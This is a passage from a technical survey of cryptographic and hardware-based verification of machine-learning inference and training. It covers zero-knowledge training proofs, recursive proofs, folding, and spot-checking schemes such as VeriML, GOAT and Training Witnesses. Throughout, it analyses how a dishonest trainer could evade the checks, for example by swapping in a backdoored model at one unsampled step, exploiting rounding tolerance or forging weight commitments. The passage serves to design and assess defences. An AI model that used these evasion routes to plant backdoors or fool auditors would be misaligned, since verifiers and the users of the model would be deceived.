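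The proofs also differ in what they establish. A Sable proof covers a complete reply, including every token, the random sampling, and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. An optional setting covers all the tokens of a reply with a looser test, but it does not check the sampling, and a provider could cut a reply short undetected. However, FlashProve hides the weights, and its protocol has a security proof written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A recursive proof, which shows that another proof is valid, could shrink Sable's large proofs, but Solberg has built only parts of one.

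These speeds depend on software written for particular models and graphics processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve, an open-source prover, took 526 seconds on 32 processor threads for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Compilers cover more kinds of network. *ZKTorch* (2025) handles Llama-2-7B and every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices, from image classifiers to speech recognition. Some claims about larger models are narrower than they seem. For example, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but gives proving times only for individual components.

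## Proving that a model was trained as declared

A *proof of training* shows that a model's weights result from running a declared training procedure on committed data. The tools for proving a forward pass also cover most of a single training step. The backward pass adds two matrix products per layer, which sum-check can also prove. The main difficulties are the weight update, the length of the run and the choice of batches.

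### What training adds to inference

The update subtracts η·dWₖ from the weights, and in fixed-point arithmetic this small number can round to zero. With 16 binary places, the smallest positive number is about 0.000015. A learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.005 give an update of 0.000005, which rounds to zero, so the weight does not change. Designers therefore need more binary places for training than for inference, and each extra place adds computation to the range checks. Popular optimisers such as Adam also divide by a square root and keep two running averages for every weight, so the prover has to carry three numbers per weight from step to step instead of one.

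A training run has thousands of steps, and each starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Proving each step separately is not enough, because the prover could prove correct steps that start from unrelated models. The prover therefore commits to the weights after every step, and the next step's proof must use that commitment for its starting weights.

Finally, training uses random batches, and a prover who controls them controls much of the result. A lender could skip every batch that contains defaults by older customers and still prove that each update was correct. Letting the prover pick a random seed doesn't help, because it can try thousands of seeds and keep the one it likes best. Instead, the verifier sends a random seed after the prover has committed to the dataset with its rows numbered. Both sides then use the seed to compute the row numbers of every batch. If the prover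 knew the seed before committing, it could number the rows to get the batches it wanted.

### What the proof has to bind together

Write Com for the commitment function. The prover shows that it knows a dataset D, initial weights θ₀ and final weights θ_T such that

Com(D) = c_D, Com(θ₀) = c₀, Com(θ_T) = c_T and θ_T = Train(D, θ₀, ρ).

The verifier sees the three commitments, the hyperparameters and the seed that determines ρ. Leaving out any of these lets the prover cheat.

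| What the proof fixes | How | What a cheater could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | commitment made before training | drop, add or replace examples |
| Initial weights | commitment, or a public seed | start from a copied or backdoored model |
| Batch order | seed from the verifier | skip some examples and repeat others |
| Hyperparameters | public part of the statement | run fewer steps or use smaller batches |
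| Final weights | commitment that the delivered model must match | deliver a different model |

If the hyperparameters include the architecture, the verifier learns it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose hiding the architecture as well. Before training, the developer would publish a single hash covering the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.

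After training, a verifier can use the commitments to ask for a proof that a particular answer came from the model behind c_T, or that the dataset behind c_D contains certain examples (Garg, Goel and colleagues, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, 2023). But c_D only fixes the data, so a regulator who receives it from a company has no assurance that the records are genuine. A client who hires a server can avoid this problem by computing c_D itself.

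### VeriDL: a test of convergence

*VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021), an early design, checks only the end of a training run instead of proving the whole run. A data owner hires a server to train a model, and a third party checks the result without access to the data. The scheme uses a *pairing*, a function e on group elements for which e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ. Given gˣ and a known weight w, the verifier can use the pairing to check a claimed value of x·w without being told x.

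1. Before handing over the data, the owner encodes every feature x as gˣ and every label y as gʸ. It hashes the encodings of each example, signs the hashes with a secret key, and multiplies the signatures into one short signature for the whole dataset.
2. The server trains until it considers the model converged, and records the average error E₁. It then trains for one more round and records the new error E₂. It sends the verifier the model, both errors, the encoded data and some intermediate values from the two rounds.
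3. The verifier checks the encoded data against the owner's signature.
4. It checks E₁. Only the first layer multiplies weights by raw features, so the verifier uses pairings to check that layer's sums and computes the later layers directly. Another pairing compares the outputs with the encoded labels.
5. It checks the extra round's backward pass and update in the same way, and then E₂.
6. It accepts if |E₁ − E₂| is at most a threshold agreed in advance.

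Dong and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, in batches of 100. Proofs stayed below 25 megabytes. The verifier caught every server that replaced the outputs of 1% of the neurons with random numbers or trained a compressed model. Checking was over a thousand times faster than retraining on encrypted data, which is very slow. They don't report how long proofs take to generate, but they describe the process as resource-intensive.

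The test shows that the error has stopped changing, which is much weaker than showing that θ_T = Train(D, θ₀, ρ). In a ReLU network with no bias terms and all weights set to zero, every activation is zero, so every gradient is zero, the extra round changes nothing, and E₁ equals E₂. A server could return this model without any training and pass. A verifier who looked at the size of the error would notice, but could not detect other shortcuts this way. The server could start from a backdoored network, or train on additional data of its own, and then train on the client's data until the error levels off. The declared initial weights don't prevent this, because any final weights equal the initial weights plus some difference.

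The test can also reject honest work. Many training runs stop after a fixed number of passes, while the error is still falling. A server that carried out such a run exactly as declared would fail the test.

A separate weakness of VeriDL's encoding, gˣ, is that it has no random part, unlike a Pedersen commitment. An image pixel has only 256 possible values, so a curious verifier can encode all of them and see which one matches.

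### Logistic regression from start to finish

Garg and colleagues prove the complete training run for a much simpler model, logistic regression. It has a single layer with one output, so there are no hidden activations, but it still needs rounding after every multiplication and a nonlinear function at the end.

A technique called *MPC-in-the-head* reduces the computation needed for rounding. The prover simulates several parties who each hold a random-looking share of the data and train the model jointly, and it commits to a record of everything each party saw. The verifier picks some of the parties at random and checks whether their records are consistent. The data stays hidden because the remaining parties' shares are not revealed. The parties can round a hidden number a by adding a random mask r, revealing a + r, and using the last digits of a + r to remove those of a. This replaces much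 of the arithmetic that rounding requires in an ordinary circuit.

The drawback is that the records grow with the length of the computation. Garg and colleagues therefore keep the simulation for the rounding and other nonlinear operations, and use short proofs for the additions and multiplications. The proof then grows with the number of examples but not the number of features. The prover can also read the data in pieces instead of keeping the whole computation in memory. Other researchers had earlier tried to prove the training of a linear model with a general-purpose system, which ran out of memory at 2,000 examples.

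The test dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, or 4 gigabytes. Checking the committed data took the prover 3,690 seconds, and proving the training took another 518. The verifier needed 26.5 seconds, and the proof was smaller than 350 megabytes. The data checks don't depend on the model, so proving the training of a second model on the same records would take only the 518 seconds.

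Ordinary training takes about one second here, or 11.5 seconds in the large finite field that the proof requires. The prover takes about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training. Verifying the proof also takes longer than training the model, so the proof doesn't save the verifier time, but it lets the verifier check the training without seeing the records.

### zkDL: proving many steps at once

Deep networks have hidden layers, and the layer-by-layer method for verifying inference has to go through them in order. Applied to training, it would have to work backwards through every layer at every training step.

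Sun and colleagues found that ReLU, the most awkward part of the proof, makes this order unnecessary. To prove ReLU, their zkDL system has to commit to the bits of each layer's result Z and of the gradient dA that comes back to it. Write s for the sign bits, with 1 for negative, and Z′ and dA′ for the rounded values. The proof then needs

A = (1 − s) ⊙ Z′ and dZ = (1 − s) ⊙ dA′.

The same bits appear in both equations, so a prover can't treat a neuron as active in the forward pass and inactive in the backward pass. The commitments also fix the values on both sides of every ReLU, so each layer of each step becomes a separate statement about committed numbers, and the prover can prove these statements in any order.

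Most of these statements have the same form, so zkDL merges them. Suppose there are N matrix products of the same size, Z⁽ⁿ⁾ = A⁽ⁿ⁾W⁽ⁿ⁾. The prover stacks them, with n as an additional index, and the verifier picks random points u, q and r. A single sum-check then proves

Z̃(u, q, r) = Σₙ Σⱼ Ĩ(u, n)·Ã(n, q, j)·W̃(n, j, r),

where Ĩ is again the extension of the identity matrix. It gives each product its own random coefficient, so an error in any one of them almost certainly makes the total wrong. Eight layers over 1,024 steps give 8,192 products. Stacking them adds 13 rounds to one sum-check and replaces 8,191 others.

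Sun and colleagues tested a fully connected network with eight hidden layers and ten million parameters, on small colour images in batches of 64. On one A100 graphics processor, proving the layers and steps one after another took 49 seconds per step. Merging the layers within each step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and also merging groups of 16 steps cut it to 0.84 seconds. Larger groups were no faster to prove because the processor ran out of memory, but their proofs were smaller and faster to check. With 1,024 steps in a group, proving took 0.86 seconds per step and checking took 0.19 seconds. Each step required 8.7 kilobytes of commitments and 33 bytes of other proof data.

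The prover must keep the weights from every step in a group until it finishes the proof. At four bytes per weight, 1,024 copies of this network take up 41 gigabytes, so Sun and colleagues divide long runs into groups instead of merging all the steps. The verifier's total work grows with the number of groups.

Checking also takes longer than the training computation. A training step for this network takes about two billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor should finish in a few milliseconds, far less than the 0.19 seconds needed for checking. As with Garg and colleagues' proof, a verifier allowed to see the data would do better to repeat the training.

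For a fully connected network, zkDL's equations cover the forward pass, a squared-error loss, the backward pass and the update for a given batch. They don't cover where the batch came from, so a verifier would also need proof that each batch contains the rows determined by the seed. Otherwise, the prover could select convenient examples.

### Recursive proofs and Kaizen

A *recursive proof* includes the verifier's check of earlier proofs in the statement it proves. Checking a proof is an ordinary calculation, so a prover can write it as a circuit and prove that the check succeeded. Each proof can therefore establish that all the earlier ones are valid, which keeps the final check short for a training run of any length.

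After step t, the prover carries forward the step number t, the commitment c_t to the current weights, the fixed commitments to the dataset and initial weights, and a single proof π_t.

1. The prover computes θₜ₊₁ from θₜ with the batch that the seed prescribes, and commits to it as cₜ₊₁.
2. It builds a circuit that makes two checks. One is that the weights behind cₜ₊₁ follow from those behind c_t by one correct training step. The other is that the verifier would accept π_t for step t and commitment c_t.
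3. It proves that both checks succeed. The result is πₜ₊₁, and the prover can discard π_t.

At the start there is no earlier proof, so the circuit checks only that c₀ is the declared commitment to the initial weights.

Suppose a verifier accepts π₅₀₀₀. By soundness, step 5,000 was correct and the prover had an acceptable π₄₉₉₉. That proof in turn implies that step 4,999 was correct and that the prover had an acceptable π₄₉₉₈, and so on back to the initial weights. The verifier checks only π₅₀₀₀, which is no larger than π₁ because each proof's circuit contains one training step and one check, however many steps came before.

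This requires the prover to prove a check at every step. If the check needs a larger circuit than the training step, the prover does most of its work on the recursion. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, was designed to keep the recursive part small. It proves each step with sum-check, whose verifier mostly evaluates small polynomials. Checking the values of committed polynomials takes more computation, and Xing and colleagues explain that Kaizen therefore combines many of these checks into one.

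The test model was VGG-11, a convolutional network for images with ten million parameters, trained with a batch size of 16. Proving took 22 minutes per step, 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs, and used at most 1/224 of their extra memory. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes a verifier 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. According to *zkLLMPoT*, the later conference version has a proving time of 882 seconds (about 15 minutes), a 1.63-megabyte proof and a checking time of 130 milliseconds. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, and can watch the error to decide when to stop.

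Of the systems for neural networks described here, only Kaizen has a verifier that does far less work than the trainer, but its prover is by far the slowest.

### Folding

*Folding* further reduces the computation needed for recursion. The prover merges two unproved claims into one claim of the same size and proves only the last merged claim, rather than checking one proof inside another.

Take the simplest claim, that x·y = z for three committed numbers. Adding two such equations together does not give another equation of the same form, so folding uses a slightly more general one:

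x·y = u·z + e.

An ordinary claim has u = 1 and e = 0. To merge claims 1 and 2, the prover first commits to the number

k = x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ − u₁z₂ − u₂z₁.

The verifier then sends a random r, and both sides form

x = x₁ + r·x₂, y = y₁ + r·y₂, z = z₁ + r·z₂, u = u₁ + r·u₂, e = e₁ + r·k + r²·e₂.

If both claims are true, so is the merged one. For example, merging 2·3 = 6 with 4·5 = 20 gives k = 10 + 12 − 20 − 6 = −4. With r = 3, the merged numbers are x = 14, y = 18, z = 66, u = 4 and e = −12. The merged claim is true because 14·18 = 252 = 4·66 − 12.

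If the prover claims that 4·5 = 21, the merged equation holds for nonzero r only if k = −5 − r. But the prover had to commit to k before it saw r, so it would have had to guess r. In a large field, its chance of guessing correctly is negligible.

A training step has millions of constraints, so x, y and z become long lists of numbers. The verifier holds only a commitment to each list, and because Pedersen commitments can be added, it can compute the commitments to the merged lists itself. The prover carries these commitments from step to step, along with u, the step number and the commitment to the current weights. Each step's circuit also checks that the previous merge followed the rules, which takes only a handful of group operations. After the last step, the prover produces one ordinary proof for the final merged claim. This claim is as large as a single training step, so the final check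 again does not depend on the length of the run.

Basic folding requires every claim to have the same circuit. Training meets this condition because it repeats one step thousands of times. The commitments must also support addition, which rules out the fast, purely hash-based commitments that some inference systems use.

### Boosted trees: when the finished model is enough

Despite the failure of VeriDL's test, a verifier can check training for some algorithms without following the whole run, because the finished model contains enough information. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves training for XGBoost, a widely used method for tables of data such as credit records. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. At each node, it tries the possible ways to split the data and takes the one with the largest gain,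 a measure of how much the split improves the predictions.

In the version that ZKBoost covers, there is no random choice. The dataset and the settings determine every split, so a verifier can check the finished trees against the rule that should have produced them. The prover commits to the trees and states which leaf each example reaches in each tree. The proof then has four parts:

- every example really does reach the stated leaf;
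- the errors of the examples in each leaf, added up from the leaves to the root, give the totals at every node;
- no other split at any node would have had a larger gain, judged by these totals;
- the values in the leaves match the totals as well.

Melissaris and colleagues show that a model passes the check if and only if it is the output of the declared algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent has no comparable check, because the final weights don't identify the training steps that produced them. Checking finished trees also saves work, because the proof never has to sort hidden examples into branches as training does. The prover supplies the running predictions between trees, so it can prove all the trees in parallel.

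The third check depends on comparisons, which a prover can fake if the proof is careless. To show that one gain is larger than another, the prover breaks their difference d into bits and reads the sign from the top bit. In a field with modulus p, d and d + p are the same element, but their top bits may differ. A prover who breaks up d + p instead could make a poor split look like the best one. ZKBoost uses a modulus of the form 2ⁿ − 1, which leaves only d = 0 ambiguous, and adds a small check for that case.

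Proving the training of 100 trees of depth 5 on 40,000 records took 53 minutes on a fast local network, with one processor thread and less than a gigabyte of memory, and 93 minutes with the delays of a long-distance connection. The fixed-point version of XGBoost was within one percentage point of the standard version's accuracy in every test. The two sides exchanged 154 gigabytes, and the verifier had to stay online throughout. Because the proof is interactive, it convinces only the verifier who took part. Melissaris and colleagues suggest a non-interactive version that anyone could check, but expect it to take longer to prove.

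### Language models: evaluation and fine-tuning

*zkLLMPoT* has "proof of training" in its title and covers language models with up to 13 billion parameters, far more than Kaizen or zkDL. But it does not prove training. The relation it proves is

v = L(f_θ(S)),

where θ is the committed model, S a set of texts, L a measure such as prediction error, and v the claimed score. This is one forward evaluation. It includes no training data, backward pass or update, which is why the cost does not grow with the length of the run.

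The auditor chooses the measure, the developer commits to the weights, and then the auditor reveals the texts. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. The auditor can use the same procedure to compare error rates between two groups of people, or to check whether the model predicts a particular text suspiciously well, which would suggest that the text was in the training data.

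For the models with just over a billion parameters, generating the proof takes less than a minute. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes but is done only once. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The proving times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, made on artificial data, rather than timings of a complete proof.

A buyer could use such a proof to check whether a secret model performs as advertised. It would not help a regulator check whether the developer used only licensed data, because a model trained on pirated books could get the same score. It would also miss a backdoor, as would any test on held-out examples.

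A real proof of training is more realistic for fine-tuning, which needs fewer steps and can leave most weights unchanged. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the trainer freezes a large weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices B and C, and the layer uses W + BC. If W has 5,000 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the trainer adjusts 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The prover commits to the frozen weights once for the whole run. It can also leave out their gradients, which account for about a third of the arithmetic in a full training step. The forward pass and the rest of the backward pass still go through the entire network.

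Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, the first system to prove such a step in full, takes about 250 seconds for one small batch on a 13-billion-parameter model. Garg and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation for simple tasks. The trainer freezes the entire model, treats its output as a list of features, and fits a logistic regression to those features. Garg and colleagues' proof already covers that kind of training.

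### How long a complete run would take

The table lists the systems that prove training itself. The figures come from different hardware and different models, so only large differences mean much.

| System | Model | Parameters | Batch size | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | logistic regression | about 1,000 | mini-batches | 70 min for the run | under 350 MB | 26.5 s for the run |
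| zkDL | fully connected network | 10 million | 64 | 0.86 s per step | 8.7 kB per step | 0.19 s per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10 million | 16 | 22 min per step | 1.36 MB for the run | 0.1 s for the run |
| ZKBoost | 100 trees of depth 5 | up to 3,200 leaves | all data | 53 min for the run | 154 GB exchanged | online throughout |

Consider a modest but realistic run: a hundred passes over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images. With batches of 64, one pass takes 782 steps and the whole run 78,200. At zkDL's speed, proving takes

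78,200 × 0.86 s ≈ 67,000 s, or about 19 hours.

Checking takes about four hours, and the commitments add up to 680 megabytes. Training should take only minutes on the same processor. A developer could speed up proving by using more processors, because zkDL's groups of steps don't depend on one another once the weights are committed. With 77 processors, one for each group of 1,024 steps, proving would take about 15 minutes.

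Kaizen's batches of 16 make 3,125 steps per pass and 312,500 in total:

312,500 × 22 min ≈ 6.9 million min, or about 13 years.

Proving would still take almost nine years with the faster conference version, though verifying the finished proof would take a tenth of a second. Part of the gap in proving time between it and zkDL comes from the network, since a convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the image and so does more arithmetic per parameter. Extra processors are also harder to use, because each recursive proof depends on the one before it.

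For language models, only fine-tuning is practical to prove. Proving a thousand LoRA steps at VeriLoRA's speed takes about three days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes millions of steps. Even at 250 seconds each, proving a million steps would take eight years, and each step of such training would take far longer to prove because it updates hundreds of billions of weights on a much larger batch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would make such training about 500,000 times as expensive.

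Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object to proofs about a fixed-point version of the training. A trainer can use fixed-point arithmetic from the start, as in zkDL and ZKBoost, but a company that spends $100 million on a run is unlikely to accept that. They instead propose a proof system that reproduces the processor's own rounding, which requires every training step to be repeatable to the last bit. They estimate that repeatability and the necessary record-keeping would add 2–10% to the cost of training, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The 2–10% excludes the cost of the proofs, which they limit by proving only parts of the run that an auditor selects at random.

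## Checking a random sample of training steps

Proving a whole training run takes so long mainly because the run has thousands of steps. A *spot check* avoids most of this work by covering only a random sample of them:

1. The prover trains the model and commits to its complete state after every step. The state consists of the weights and anything else the next step needs, such as Adam's running averages.
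2. The verifier picks some steps at random.
3. For each of these steps, the prover shows that one correct training step leads from the state before it to the state after it. It can supply a proof, or reveal the inputs and let the verifier or a trusted device repeat the step.

A single wrong step is enough for the verifier to reject the run.

### How many steps to check

A step is false if the state after it does not follow from the state before it. If a fraction f of all steps are false, a randomly chosen step is correct with probability 1 − f, and s independently chosen steps are all correct with probability (1 − f)ˢ. The verifier therefore catches the prover with probability

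1 − (1 − f)ˢ.

For f = 1%, a 95% chance of detection requires 0.99ˢ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives s ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the verifier needs 299 samples.

| False steps | Samples for 95% detection | Samples for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not contain the length of the run, so sampling saves the most on long runs. In the earlier example of a hundred passes over CIFAR-10, 299 samples are 0.4% of the 78,200 steps. With Kaizen's smaller batches, the same run has 312,500 steps. Proving all of them would take 13 years, but proving 299 would take four and a half days.

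Some systems instead check each step with a fixed probability p. The probability that k false steps all go unchecked is then (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, a prover can falsify 68 steps and still have an even chance of passing.

A random sample will probably miss a single false step. A verifier that checks 299 of 78,200 steps has only a 0.4% chance of including it, and would have to check 95% of the run for a 95% chance. This matters less if the server cheats to save work, because it has to skip many steps to do so, as every correct step requires the full computation. But a server can plant a backdoor with one false step, by preparing a tampered model separately, swapping it in at that step and training correctly before and after.

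### Why the commitment comes first

If the prover knew the sample in advance, it could compute those steps correctly and invent the rest. It must therefore commit to every state before the verifier chooses which steps to check.

As in a full proof of training, the commitments also tie each step to its place in the run. If the verifier asks about step 10,000, that step must start from the state recorded after step 9,999 and end in the state recorded after step 10,000.

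The prover must also be able to produce any state the verifier asks for. For a network with ten million weights at four bytes each, 78,200 copies would take up about 3 terabytes. Instead, the prover can save a full copy every 50 steps, keep only the commitments for the others, and recompute a missing state from the last saved copy. Recomputing it takes about 25 ordinary training steps per sample.

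### Proving the sampled steps: VeriML

*VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) combines sampling with succinct proofs for a client who hires a server to train a model. The client supplies the data and a seed for the batches, and checks the training before paying. The server keeps the model secret until it is paid, so the proofs must hide the weights. After a successful check, the server delivers the encrypted model, and a blockchain contract pays it for revealing the key.

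VeriML covers linear regression, logistic regression, neural networks, support vector machines, K-means clustering and decision trees. Linear regression needs only fixed-point arithmetic. The other algorithms contain operations that are awkward in a circuit, and Zhao and colleagues adapt them as follows:

- In logistic regression and neural networks, the cubic −0.004x³ + 0.197x + 0.5 replaces the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function. It is a close fit for x between −5 and 5.
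- In neural networks, the server supplies the matrix products and the circuit only tests them, using Freivalds' check. Softmax uses squares instead of exponentials.
- For divisions and square roots, as in support vector machines, the server supplies the result and the circuit multiplies back.
- In K-means, the server states each point's distance to the nearest cluster centre. The circuit subtracts the distances to all centres from it and expects one zero and otherwise negative numbers.
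- For decision trees, the client groups the data into histograms, which shortens the input. The verifier samples nodes of the tree instead of training steps, and each node's histogram must equal the sum of its children's.

The cubic had little effect on accuracy. The model scored 95.6% on handwritten digits, compared with 95.5% using the real sigmoid, and 86.2% on census data, compared with 87.8%.

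With batches of 128, a linear regression step took 36 milliseconds to compute, 0.51 seconds to prove and 7.5 milliseconds to check. A step for a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons took 1.5 seconds to compute, 16.7 seconds to prove and 1.2 seconds to check. The computing times are for the circuit's own arithmetic, which is much slower than an ordinary machine-learning library. Checking a step of the network therefore saves the client almost no time over repeating it, and the savings come from checking so few steps.

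For 100,000 steps of linear regression with 30% of them false, Zhao and colleagues put the server's extra work at about 2.2% of the training time. They use 10 samples to detect false steps with 95% probability and 14 for 99%, one more than necessary in each case. The server has more work to do if the client wants to detect a smaller share of false steps. If 1% of the neural network's steps were false, detecting this with 95% probability would take the server about 83 minutes for 299 proofs and another three hours to recompute missing states. This is about 11% of the 42 hours that training would take at the same speed.

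VeriML's commitments are weaker than they should be. Hashing all the weights inside a circuit takes a lot of computation, so the server multiplies each weight by a random coefficient, adds up the products and hashes only the sum. Zhao and colleagues argue that false weights are very unlikely to give the right sum. But the server knows the coefficients before it commits, so it can search for false weights that do. With coefficients 3 and 5, for example, the weights (10, 4) and (5, 7) both give 50. Committing to the full list of weights would prevent this, but each proof would require more computation.

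The basic protocol also does not prove that the delivered model is the one the server trained. Zhao and colleagues assume that a server gains nothing by delivering a fake model after doing the training, and suggest an additional proof for clients who doubt this.

### Recomputing steps in trusted hardware: GOAT

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can check a sampled step by repeating it, without any proof. Enclaves are too slow to train large networks on their own, so *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) uses an untrusted graphics processor for the training and an enclave on the same server to check some of the steps.

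For every step, the enclave chooses the batch and supplies all random numbers. The graphics processor computes the gradients and reports them, and the enclave updates the weights itself. The enclave decides at random whether to check the step only after this update, so the report acts as the commitment. It can run the checks later, while training continues. If it finds no errors by the end, it signs the finished model together with a hash of the dataset. The graphics processor sees the data unencrypted, so GOAT is meant for data that need not stay secret, such as public photographs of traffic signs.

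GOAT was 2 to 20 times faster than training inside the enclave alone. Part of the gain comes from a quick random test for matrix products, which made checking about 2.2 times faster for VGG networks and 1.2 times faster for ResNets. If the enclave checks one step in ten, the combined speedup for VGG is about 22 times.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues calculate that checking 10% of steps is enough for 99.9% detection if an attacker alters five steps in every hundred thousand. This holds only for very long runs. Detection reaches 99.9% once there are 66 altered steps, which takes 1.3 million steps at that rate. In a run of 100,000 steps, the attacker would alter only five, and the enclave would have a 41% chance of detecting the attack.

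GOAT limits how much any one step can change the model, so that attacks with few false steps are useless. The enclave *clips* the gradients before each update, restricting every entry to a narrow range. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the limit was 0.0005 and the initial learning rate was 0.1, so a step could move a weight by at most 0.00005, ignoring the optimiser's momentum. An attacker therefore has to falsify many steps, any of which might be checked. In 30 training runs without an attack, clipping hardly affected accuracy as long as the learning rate was suitable.

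Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested this defence with backdoor attacks on three image datasets. The attacker added images with a trigger pattern to the batches until the backdoor worked, then stopped, and resumed if later training weakened it. Attacking too early wasted effort because further training soon removed the backdoor, and near the end of training the learning rate was usually too low for the attack to work. Attacks at randomly scattered steps failed. All these attacks used poisoned images, but a hostile graphics processor can report arbitrary gradients. Gradients that move the model directly towards the weights of a backdoored model might need fewer steps, so the experiments don't establish the minimum number of steps an attack needs.

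### Sampling participants' work in federated learning

In federated learning, the enclave can be on either side. *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, presents TrustFL, which puts an enclave on every participant's machine. The participant trains on its own graphics processor, and its enclave repeats randomly chosen parts of the work. The raw data never leave the participant. According to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), this method is 10 to 100 times faster than training entirely in enclaves.

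Participants commit to their work with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) explains that each participant learns which rounds will be checked only after stating which ones it has completed. A fixed rule also gives each participant different training data in every round, so it cannot pass off an old update as new.

Li and colleagues (2024) put the enclave on the server, so participants need no special hardware. According to Rizzini and colleagues, the server retrains a random sample of a participant's epochs (passes over its data) and accepts the update only if the results match. The enclave handles the nonlinear operations and passes the linear ones to a graphics processor. One check of VGG19, a large image network, took 21.4 seconds.

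But the server needs the participants' data to retrain, so they must send it to the enclave over an encrypted channel. Their raw data then leave their own machines, which federated learning usually avoids. Two hospitals that are not allowed to exchange records might still accept an enclave run by a third party, but they would depend on its hardware for confidentiality as well as for correct results. With TrustFL, a broken enclave would let a participant fake its training but would not expose that participant's data to anyone else.

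Zhang and Muhr, in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems*, combine enclave tests with a smart contract and find that a small number of tests is enough to keep participants honest if they care only about money. Suppose a participant saves $1 by faking a round and loses a $200 deposit if caught. If 1% of rounds are checked, the average loss from faking a round is $2, twice the saving. A participant who wants to sabotage the model may accept that loss.

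### When honest runs disagree

Floating-point rounding complicates this check, as it does proofs of inference, because honestly repeating a training step on another processor or with other software can give a slightly different result. Each step starts from the previous result, so tiny differences can grow. Repeating the whole run may produce a different model, as *VerifiableFL* (2024) points out.

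Spot checks reduce this problem because each check starts from a recorded state and covers only one step or a short series of steps. A small difference remains if the verifier uses different hardware, or if an enclave on an ordinary processor repeats a graphics processor's work. The verifier can allow for this difference by accepting any result within some tolerance of the recorded one.

A cheater can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.000001 in each weight. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.0005, the correct update is only 0.0000005, so a server that left the weight unchanged would pass. A server could also push a weight in a chosen direction by the full tolerance at every step. Over 78,200 steps this could add up to 0.078, which is larger than many of the weights in a large network. Checking more steps would not help, because each of these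 steps passes the check.

The tolerance has to be much smaller than a typical update, which may be impossible if the trainer and checker use different hardware. Training in fixed-point arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. Without it, the checker has to repeat the step on the same kind of hardware and with the same software as the trainer.

### Training Witnesses: checks on the trainer's own machine

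Jia and colleagues proposed *Proof-of-Learning*, an early spot check for deep learning, in 2021. The trainer saves the model's weights at frequent intervals, and a verifier repeats selected stretches of the run. Later work found the method's guarantee weaker than first thought. Liu and Sharma (2026) write in *Training Witnesses* that saving the weights so often is also impractical for large models. Their system replaces most of the saved weights with short fingerprints and repeats the sampled steps on the trainer's own machine.

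A program running alongside the training does the following at every step:

1. It records a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state, both before and after the update.
2. It computes a random-looking number from everything recorded so far, which selects the step for checking with a probability of 1%.
3. If the step is selected, the program repeats it from the earlier state and compares the results.
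4. It signs the record, links it to the previous one by a hash, and replaces the signing key.

Without repeating any training steps, anyone can later verify the signatures, the links between records, the selection of steps and the results of the checks, and compare the finished model with its fingerprint. The records also contain hashes of short stretches of the training text, so a verifier who has a particular passage can look up whether the model trained on it.

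To compute a fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, thin random matrix and hashes the product. If the thin matrix has l columns, changing l or fewer weights in any row always changes the product. The verifier may compute the finished model's fingerprint on different hardware, so the comparison allows for small rounding errors. The repeated steps run on the original hardware, where Liu and Sharma found that training gave results identical to the last bit.

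Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two graphics processors, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. With 1% of steps checked, it almost always caught added, removed or replaced training data when the amount was large enough for effective poisoning. In another test, they searched for weights that would change a finished model's output but keep its fingerprint. Every attempt that noticeably changed the output failed the check.

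The poisoning tests spread the altered data evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. A trainer who swapped in another model at a single step would have a 99% chance of escaping a check of 1% of the steps, and the system has no equivalent of GOAT's clipping.

The mathematical guarantee is also far weaker than the measured results. In the worst case, a false step changes only l + 1 weights in a way that the fingerprint misses, and the program has to find one of them by comparing a single randomly chosen weight. For a model with 2.02 billion weights and a fingerprint with 20 columns, the guaranteed chance of catching such a step is

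0.01 × 21 / 2,020,000,000,

or about one in ten billion. Real tampering usually changes far more weights, which explains the better results in practice.

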